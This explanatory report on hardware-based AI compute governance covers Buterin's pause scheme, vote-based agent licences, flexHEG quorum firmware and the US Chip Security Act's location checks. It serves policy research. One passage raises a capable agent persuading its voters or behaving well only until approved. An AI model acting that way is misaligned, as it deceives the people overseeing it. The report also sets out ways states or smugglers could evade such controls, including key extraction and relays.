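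Buterin's scheme does not require inspecting workloads, so it protects trade secrets better than the selective proposals do. But it also stops a great deal of harmless work.

### Old chips and secret factories

The promised 90–99% cut also depends on how much of the world's hardware has the lock. Suppose total AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has a lock from now on, and nobody retires an old chip. Unlocked chips would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. The scheme would take 3.3 years to cover 90% of computing power and 6.6 years to cover 99%, and Buterin was assuming that perhaps five years remained. Coverage would grow faster if owners retired some old chips, as they would. Firmware licences could also cover existing chips, though Al Ramiah and colleagues rate this method's resistance to tampering as low.

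A state could also build its own unlocked chips. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that when a critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that it would be daunting. He argued that it was still easier than other pauses, because countries would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began. Anyone who cheated would then have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, instead of secretly flipping some switches.

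This works well against a government that changes its mind during the pause. It works less well against one that planned to cheat all along, because that government could do the months of preparation before the pause, and even one that started late might finish well within two years. A government planning to cheat might even want to trigger a pause, since its rivals would stop and it would not. The random inspections Buterin proposes would therefore have to cover chip factories as well as data centres.

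*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation in July 2026, includes factory inspections. In its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either country halt them at any time. Until that software is ready, they would have cruder kill switches. This resembles Buterin's veto, but with two governments instead of three international bodies.

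Many critics called the plan dystopian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments already register and inspect the makers of addictive medicines, and that AI chips come from fewer factories, owned by larger companies. The essay concedes some costs to freedom, including a ban on training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. Buterin, however, calls his own scheme a stopgap, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

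IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace", or slow down, automated AI research through international coordination. IFP itself recommends that the government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Both proposals leave open who would hold the keys.

### Licences that depend on a vote

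*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) takes the opposite approach to Buterin's. Its licence names one AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) and sets a computing budget and an expiry date. The people the agent affects decide each period whether to renew the licence.

Each verified person has some amount of a special governance currency, and can spend it on authorising the agent or on halting it. The agent has no currency and can't vote. If supporters contribute x₁, x₂ and so on, their support is

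S⁺ = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²

and the same formula gives the opposition, S⁻. It comes from quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl devised to give projects with many small backers more weight. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. Support is (5 × 2)² = 100 and opposition is 36, so the supporters win even though the objector spent more than all of them together.

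The agent may start if S⁺ reaches a minimum, S⁺ − S⁻ exceeds a set margin, and an outside safety certification is in force. A running agent needs a smaller margin to continue, which keeps it from switching on and off with every small change in opinion. Its computing budget is

β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻))

where ρ is a function that rises with net support and Γ is a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set. A guarantee processor, a second processor sealed in with the AI chip, would enforce the ceiling. No licence could exceed it, however popular the agent was.

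The hardware checks the licence's signature but has no access to the votes. Chandra and colleagues therefore treat whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority, and suggest giving the key to a quorum of the stakeholders' representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent. A dishonest key holder could license an agent that the voters had rejected or refuse one they had approved. The ceiling at least limits the first kind of abuse. In Buterin's scheme, the three bodies could let everything run at full power if all of them were captured.

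Unlike voting by stake, the formula is also very vulnerable to Sybil attacks. If the objector in the example split the 36 among three false identities, the opposition would rise to (3 × √12)² = 108 and defeat the supporters. Chandra and colleagues assume that somebody else has already verified that each voter is a distinct person.

Their results are theorems, with no experiments. The main theorem states that, in an efficient equilibrium, the agent runs exactly when the support people would give at their full willingness to pay meets the minimum and exceeds the opposition by the required margin. It assumes that everyone knows how much the agent is worth to everyone else. The proof also assumes that objectors who expect to lose are no worse off for contributing, but under the model's rules their contributions are spent when the agent goes ahead. These objectors would do better to contribute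 almost nothing, which would make the opposition look smaller than it was. The theorem seems to require refunding them, which the rules don't do.

Chandra and colleagues limit the model to agents with a definable community and reversible effects, such as one that allocates resources on a city's electricity grid. They exclude catastrophic harm, where the safety ceiling must override any vote, so the model cannot replace an emergency pause. They also do not resolve what they consider the hardest problem, which is that a capable agent could persuade the voters who decide whether it runs, or behave well just long enough to win their support.

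## AI chips governed by a quorum of states

Buterin's three bodies can only let all industrial AI hardware run or stop all of it. A quorum could be more selective if the hardware could check how its owner was using it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, which they call flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the group, came up with the idea, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned a three-part report on it.

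AI chips governed by a quorum of states are designed for rival states that want limits on AI but won't show each other how they build it. No outside inspector has the trust of every major power, so the design relies instead on hardware that all of them can examine.

### Inside the enclosure

Each AI chip goes into a sealed enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way in and out. The processor encrypts whatever leaves, so that only the intended recipient can read it, and signs statements about the chip's work with its own private key. Its design and code are public, so any state can search them for backdoors.

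A fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall could detect a drill or a probe. Breaking the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers circuits that erase every secret inside, including the private key. The chip can still calculate, but it can no longer sign a statement that anyone would believe. That may be enough for an agreement that only requires states to report honestly. To stop a state from openly breaking the rules, the enclosure would also have to destroy the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it or blowing many microscopic fuses.

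Petrie's off-switch spreads thousands of security blocks across a chip, whereas a flexHEG relies on one processor behind one wall. Ansari considers the wall easier to harden but warns that the processor becomes a single point of failure. He also says it is unclear how much sending all traffic through the processor would reduce performance. For encryption alone, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from memory would take about 11%, though dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently.

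### One rule, from signature to proof

If five states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, engineers write the limit into the guarantee processor's firmware. Each state reads the code, computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. When a data centre loads the update, the guarantee processor computes the hash again and checks each signature against its list of authorised public keys. It counts only one signature per state and accepts the firmware once it has enough valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne set out the whole procedure in about thirty lines of code.

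This solves a problem with Petrie's off-switch, whose key holders would be signing random numbers. Here they sign a rule that they can read.

The limit has to apply across many chips. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶, so a forbidden training run would be split among many thousands of chips. Each guarantee processor therefore logs how many operations every chip has contributed to the data it now holds, and attaches this log to whatever it sends. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips in both logs, keeps the higher figure.

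The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only running totals, B would send back a total of 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. With separate entries, A's log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

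Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips takes about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. The log would add a large overhead to short messages, but they suggest that some processors could summarise the logs of whole groups.

A developer might try to start the count again by saving a half-trained model and feeding it into a new run as "data". To prevent this, an auditor could inspect outside data and vouch for its hash, or the system could make new data wait. With a wait of three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne give 30, which counts a wait that the first run doesn't need.)

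If the states want the hardware to enforce the limit, the guarantee processor blocks any operation that would take a model past the limit. If they only want proof, the processor lets the work continue and signs a certificate. The processors combine their detailed records into a single claim, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations", and the other states learn nothing about the model's design, its data or even the exact total.

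It is harder for a country to prove that it has trained no oversized model at all. It has to produce certificates for everything its chips did, including idle time, and these must add up to the full capacity of its data centres, because any chips left out could have been used to train such a model.

### Who gains from forced updates

A new limit achieves little if operators can decline to install it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which each update expires after a set time, for example three months, and the device locks if no newer update has arrived. With that lifetime, an operator can ignore a new limit for three months at most. A shorter lifetime would reduce this delay but make a late signature more likely to stop honest users' work.

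In the basic scheme, every approver has to sign every update, which prevents a majority from writing rules against one member. But because updates are mandatory and expire, any approver could also shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next one. Such a shutdown would especially benefit a state that had secretly found a way around its own enclosures.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group extend the current rules when the full group can't agree on new ones. With five approvers, the size of that group has these effects:

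| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals needed to lock all the chips | States that could secretly prolong old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | All five | Any one |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 of 5 | Any one | Only all five together |

The last column matters when the rules get stricter. Suppose all five states sign a lower limit, and one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old limit for a few of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer rule exists. Other states could demand remote attestation of every chip's firmware version, but the cheating state could claim that some chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in hardware that won't sign two conflicting documents, and leave the details to future research.

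Requiring a majority is a reasonable compromise among five approvers but a worse one among three, because any two of the three could refuse an extension until the third gave in to their demands.

### From one owner to many states

The same hardware would work with almost any set of signatories. An owner could keep sole control of a chip and use the guarantee processor only to prove things to others. The owner could also make a binding commitment, which puts the chip under a rule for a fixed period that even the owner can't shorten. Two rivals could exchange such commitments without creating a common authority. Each might be afraid to go first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest they take turns, committing some of their chips each time.

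A government could require an operating licence for chips in its territory. Several governments could also share that power, with each licence requiring a signature from either any one of them or all of them, depending on the rule they adopt.

States could also vote on individual training runs. One of Aarne and Petrie's options lets each bloc veto runs that would push past the existing frontier. They don't expect blocs to use the veto regularly, but they expect a country that is behind in AI to threaten to use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The threat is supposed to reassure a weaker state that might otherwise start a war, though a similar threat looked like blackmail in Buterin's scheme.

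Majority voting would be quicker than unanimity, and one reckless member couldn't block a necessary rule. But a coalition could, for example, vote to slow down a type of chip that one country mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone. If an update needs seven votes out of ten, that takes four. (They give the number as n − k, which would be three, but the other seven votes would then be enough to pass the update.)

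A majority could also change the voting system, because an update can alter the list of signatories and the number of signatures the next update needs. Under a 4-of-5 rule, four states could expel the fifth and then lower the threshold to one. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so the states could require unanimity for changes to the voting rules. They would have to adopt this requirement from the start, since any two states could block its adoption later.

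### Limits on the quorum

A baseline ruleset would protect some computing from the signatories. When a chip's firmware expired, the chip would fall back to a restricted mode instead of locking completely. In this mode it might run anything, but only in a small cluster with links to the outside too slow for anyone to combine many such clusters into a large one. The limit could roughly match the computing power that criminals could get anyway.

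The baseline could also include allowed workloads, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. Once the authorities had signed a workload as safe, no later vote could forbid it. If they did this for the most popular models, most of the chips that serve users might never need an operating licence, and the signatories would have power mainly over development.

Both protections are hard to correct. Nobody could force owners to patch a security hole in the baseline, because if the signatories could change the baseline at will, it wouldn't protect anyone from them. A model that looked safe when the authorities signed it might turn out to be dangerous years later. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states able to approve their own workloads might use that power to escape the common rules.

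The enclosure's self-destruct mechanism is separate from the guarantee processor, and nobody can trigger it remotely. A hostile quorum, or a thief with its keys, could therefore lock the world's flexHEG chips but couldn't use this mechanism to destroy them. If the states later settled their dispute, they could sign an update to make the chips work again.

Dalrymple's original vision included a stronger limit, in which the first ruleset would restrict all later ones, so no future vote could, for instance, make chips report their owners' activities to a government. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, consider this most likely infeasible in early versions. Somebody would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a program to recognise them, then put the definitions in firmware that nobody could correct. The first signatories would also have to want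 to restrict their own future votes.

A cruder option is to make updates voluntary. Owners would install only those that gave them more freedom, so the rules could be loosened but never tightened. This protects owners very well, but it would suit only states willing to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more.

### Whether states could break or rig the hardware

Petrie and Aarne think that nation states can probably break today's best enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Four commercial products hold the highest American rating for physical protection, but enclosures of this type protect small cryptographic processors. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through while keeping probes out.

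AI chips also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Technicians can't open a sealed enclosure to replace a part, so the operator would have to include spare chips before sealing it or discard the whole unit after a failure. Enclosures with more chips would have failures more often.

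Ansari argues that the protection needed depends on the attacker. Companies that want to avoid licence fees will mostly look for weak firmware, which good existing security practice can deal with. Well-funded non-state groups can buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power use or disrupts its voltage as it checks a signature. Against states, he would settle for hardware that shows evidence of an attack, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting cheating rather than making it impossible.

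That standard suits an agreement to report honestly, but not rules that the hardware is supposed to enforce. By the time the other states find evidence that one of them has tampered with its chips, that state may already be training AI systems without restriction.

A state that helps to design or make the hardware could also sabotage it in advance. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, and think a flaw in a physical enclosure would be even harder to spot than one in an algorithm. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor to break the rules. However, this amounts to a 2-of-2 quorum, so either bloc could use a backdoor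 to stop the chips.

Inspectors would also watch the factories, assign finished devices to customers at random and take some apart. If they tested one device in 1,000 and a batch contained 1,000 sabotaged ones, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and they would still have to recognise the sabotage. Breaking a training limit takes many compromised chips, so a 63% risk of discovery might deter it. But Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and the chance of picking that device would be only 0.1%.

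### Chips outside the system

New hardware doesn't affect chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build flexHEGs into the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. Retrofitting some existing chips with guarantee processors and enclosures could be faster, although an attacker might find the added parts easier to separate from the chip.

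States would have to count and register the remaining chips, then inspect them to ensure nobody was assembling them into a large cluster. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find most of them, because a few large companies own the great majority, but admit that proving the absence of secret government data centres would be very difficult. Any state with its own chip factories could leave the agreement gradually by going back to ordinary chips.

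Researchers disagree about how much damage scattered chips could do. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever use huge numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful for its time. Ansari is more worried, and cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models were far from the frontier, but the method would let a developer combine many small stocks of old chips that inspectors had individually judged harmless.

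### What a chip can't see

Even perfect hardware could monitor only the computation. A model that searches a program for security holes does the same work whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also avoid a limit on the number of operations by training several specialised models, each below the limit, and using ordinary software to send each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues think such a system would be less capable than a single large model, so they would set the limits lower to allow for it.

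Problems like these undermine another part of Dalrymple's vision, in which chips would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them. If a chip can't detect misuse, its owner has to share some information with somebody who can. If the enclosure isn't perfect, inspectors have to visit, so they need a list of owners and addresses.

### Rules or reports

Perhaps surprisingly, Aarne and Petrie don't think that a binding quorum is the most stable use of their hardware. They model two blocs that have an agreement and might cheat. Let w be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the first cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't. Losing the race is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

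w × (1 − p) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc should keep its word unless cheating first would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, that threshold falls to 56%. The paper also states that the agreement is safe, whatever the chance of winning, if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/w, where w is the value of winning relative to the agreement. In the first example, 1/w is 67%. By the paper's own inequality, the correct threshold is 1 − 1/w, or 33%, so a smaller risk of catastrophe is enough to keep the agreement safe in that example.

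The result depends heavily on q, which depends on how quickly the other bloc can respond. Under an agreement to report, both blocs have unrestricted chips, so the victim can join the race as soon as it detects the cheating. Under a binding ruleset, the cheat may have spent years learning to disable its enclosures, while the victim's chips are still bound by the old rules, which the victim can't change without the cheat's signature. Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting is probably more stable, unless a cheat could win or cause a catastrophe within hours.

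A reporting agreement would leave the quorum with much less to do. The states would still need to agree on the firmware that produces the reports, but none of them could use that firmware to stop another state's chips.

### What exists and what is on paper

The April 2025 reports propose a full flexHEG for others to build. Their clearest example of working hardware is a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail from outside the chip. These measurements could help identify what the chip is doing, but the prototype doesn't put a processor on the chip's data path. Petrie and colleagues also cite a prototype that used the security features of existing chips to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Open designs for small security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, could be a starting point for the guarantee processor.

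Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. If the result is easy to fit to existing machines, deployment could follow within two to four years. They would first develop an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, and they leave one that could withstand a determined state as a possible separate project. ARIA paid for the reports, a much smaller commitment than paying for the hardware.

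A year later Ansari found that nobody had manufactured a flexHEG or tested one against physical attack. His April 2026 review sorts its twenty mechanisms into four levels of readiness, and some appear at more than one level because they come in several versions:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
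| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG certificates, off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

The mechanisms an international treaty would most need are mostly in the bottom two rows. Quorum approval is in the last row, below the flexHEG.

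Ansari also thinks time is limited, because governments can require new features in every advanced chip only while a few companies make nearly all of them. He expects that concentration to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. Work that began in April 2026 would lead to widespread deployment between late 2031 and 2034, according to the CNAS development estimate he uses.

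## The US chip-tracking bill and the kill-switch dispute

No treaty yet gives a group of states any say over AI chips, but the United States already has considerable power over them on its own. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China. The Chip Security Act would extend this power beyond the sale by requiring checks that exported chips have not ended up in forbidden countries. The US Secretary of Commerce would choose the checks, with no vote for foreign governments or buyers, and chip designers such as Nvidia would have to implement them.

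By 9 December 2026 Congress was close to passing the bill. Negotiators had added it to the annual defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report that draws on the South China Morning Post. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the package that day, before a final vote in both chambers.

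### How the bill changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that smuggled chips power Chinese companies' AI models and that the bill would make existing export controls more effective.

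The first and strictest version, the Senate text on the U.S. Congress website, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered. A July draft on the U.S. House of Representatives website also allowed on-site audits and company certifications. By August, an amendment posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had extended the deadline to a year. According to the think tank American Compass, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026.

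Supporters then attached the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House approved its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, mainly because Democrats objected to the war in Iran. The chip measures had support from both parties. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The package also included a bill to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and another to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

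### What the bill would require

Huizenga set out detailed terms in June 2026 in a proposed addition to the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed some of them since. The amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include measures that don't involve the chip at all:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
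- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another body the Secretary considers reliable
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted "landmark" server
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip to a "destination of concern"

Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary adds. The Secretary also chooses among the mechanisms and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. Under the amendment, the Secretary must consult the secretaries of state, defence and energy, but they have no veto. The Secretary may waive the requirements with 30 days' notice to Congress if they burden American competitiveness too much and certain other conditions are met.

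The amendment allows 210 days for a report to Congress, 270 days for draft rules and a year for final rules. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, compares the committee's version of March 2026 with the original and finds that most of the deadlines had grown:

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
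| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, but reporting is optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The March version of the bill required the final rule to include a duty to tell the government when a check failed, but under the June version the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could find that a thousand chips had stopped responding and have no obligation under the Act to report it.

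If the Act became law in December 2026 on these terms, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027. The Secretary could take until December 2030 to require stronger ones.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The June text also applies no requirements to chips inside the United States, so chips bought there and smuggled out might have no tracking at all. Designers could close this gap by putting the same software on every chip they sell.

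### Locating a chip by timing its reply

A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most

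300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

from the server. For a server in Singapore, that is enough to show that a chip is not in China, because even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away.

The real distance is usually much less than 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a 10-millisecond reply over fibre comes from within 1,000 km. But a smuggler might use a faster radio or satellite link, so 1,500 km is the safer limit.

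Delays make the estimate less useful but not false. Cables take indirect routes, routers queue messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip 500 km away could reply in about 5 milliseconds over a direct fibre, but if congestion stretches that to 16, the server can establish only that the chip is within 2,400 km. A server in Singapore could then no longer rule out southern China. Since delays can only add time, the server can send many signals and use the fastest reply.

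An owner could also deliberately delay replies, but this would only make the chip look further away. The server should therefore treat a fast reply as evidence that the chip is near, and a slow one as a reason to investigate rather than a measurement of distance.

Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves a relay computer next to the server in Singapore. The relay receives the random number almost immediately but can't sign it, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, and wait for the signature. The round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 over fibre, too slow to pass a 10-millisecond test. A VPN, which hides a computer's internet address, wouldn't avoid this delay.

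The relay succeeds if the smuggler has extracted the chip's private key, because it can then sign the number without contacting the chip and reply in well under a millisecond, wherever the chip is.

Guangzhou is about 800 km from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from either city. Vietnam would need a stricter time limit or several servers whose ranges overlap only outside China.

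*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Washington think tank IAPS, found that software-only location verification seemed feasible and relatively cheap. According to the study, timed signals are much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and they are precise enough for export controls. The study also suggests combining them with a central register of chips.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using the chip. A critic points out in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a processor in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The separate bill on Blackwell sales would try to address this kind of remote access.

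### The CSET study

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure appears in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but it isn't CSET's own estimate.

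Feldgoise explains that such figures are so uncertain because researchers have to guess what share of the smuggling trade remains hidden. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten schemes, which give a minimum total. The true total is twice that if half the trade is hidden, and ten times that if 90% is.

Individual smuggling cases can be large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and each sale is a chance to divert them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has very limited resources to track them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the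 new export control battleground*.

The CSET researchers compared five types of check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed signals. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure, and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria.

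They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Timed signals caught at least as many chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This seems plausible, since checking one more chip with existing software costs little, while inspectors have to travel to each site. But the result only ranks the two methods and doesn't show that timed signals would catch most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says the signals have serious limitations.

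CSET recommends that the bureau initially accept any method that meets the four criteria. It also recommends using inspections to supplement timed signals, especially to follow up suspicious results. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. The bill may be more lenient than CSET's criteria, because it could let a company satisfy the rule with its own attestation.

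### What the chip industry says

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says that location features could give attackers a new way into the computers that contain the chips, including computers belonging to American allies.

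Foster, who co-leads the bill, says Nvidia was more optimistic in private. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him during technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. The claim therefore depends on Foster's memory alone, and he wants the bill to pass.

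Nvidia's later actions make his account easier to believe. In December 2025 the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and it confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use this software, which can track chips for US government audits. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) also reports the requirement.

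Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

It is hard to call basic tracking infeasible when the largest chip designer requires some of its customers to use it. The industry's objection now looks strongest as a warning about scale and security. Using timed signals to track many thousands of chips in dozens of countries, some with hostile owners, would be new and largely untested. Fleet Intelligence doesn't show how well tracking would work against an owner who tried to fake the results.

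### The H20 dispute

China raised the possibility of a hidden off-switch in Nvidia's H20 chip weeks after the bill appeared. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with reduced performance to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the chip and provide documents.

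The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in a blog post that chips should never have kill switches either, because criminals and hostile states would look for ways to use them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He did accept optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

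Outsiders could do little to check either side's position. A chip that behaves normally in every test might still respond to a secret command, so Nvidia couldn't prove that its chips had no kill switch by letting people test them. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. According to press reports, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks.

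American actions didn't make reassurance easier. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* describes the administration's interest in adding location tracking to advanced chips. Reuters then reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. This didn't contradict Nvidia's denial, because the devices were trackers in shipments rather than backdoors in the chips, but it confirmed that US authorities were willing to track hardware without telling the buyer.

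### From tracker to off-switch

The June text says that nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside an approved area. A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. On a plain reading, the bill neither requires nor forbids a kill switch. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law, and nothing prevents a chip maker from adding an off-switch on its own initiative.

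How much technical work it would take to go from tracking chips to disabling them remotely depends on which mechanism the Secretary chooses. On-site audits give nobody a remote switch. Monitoring software that runs on the owner's computers is a weak switch because the owner can delete it and keep using the chip, though they might lose a contract with Nvidia.

A timed location check in firmware is much closer to an operating licence. It already uses a private key in the chip, code that responds to a server, and a server that checks the response. It would become a licence, much like Petrie's firmware design, if engineers added a rule that the chip stops without the server's signed approval. A tracker alone would let the owner disconnect the chip from the internet and keep computing indefinitely, but the added rule would prevent this.

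The attestation option may give an American company the most power. It requires the company to keep continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A company that operates a data centre can already turn it off, so it could cut off foreign customers who rent chips under this option without needing a kill switch in the chips.

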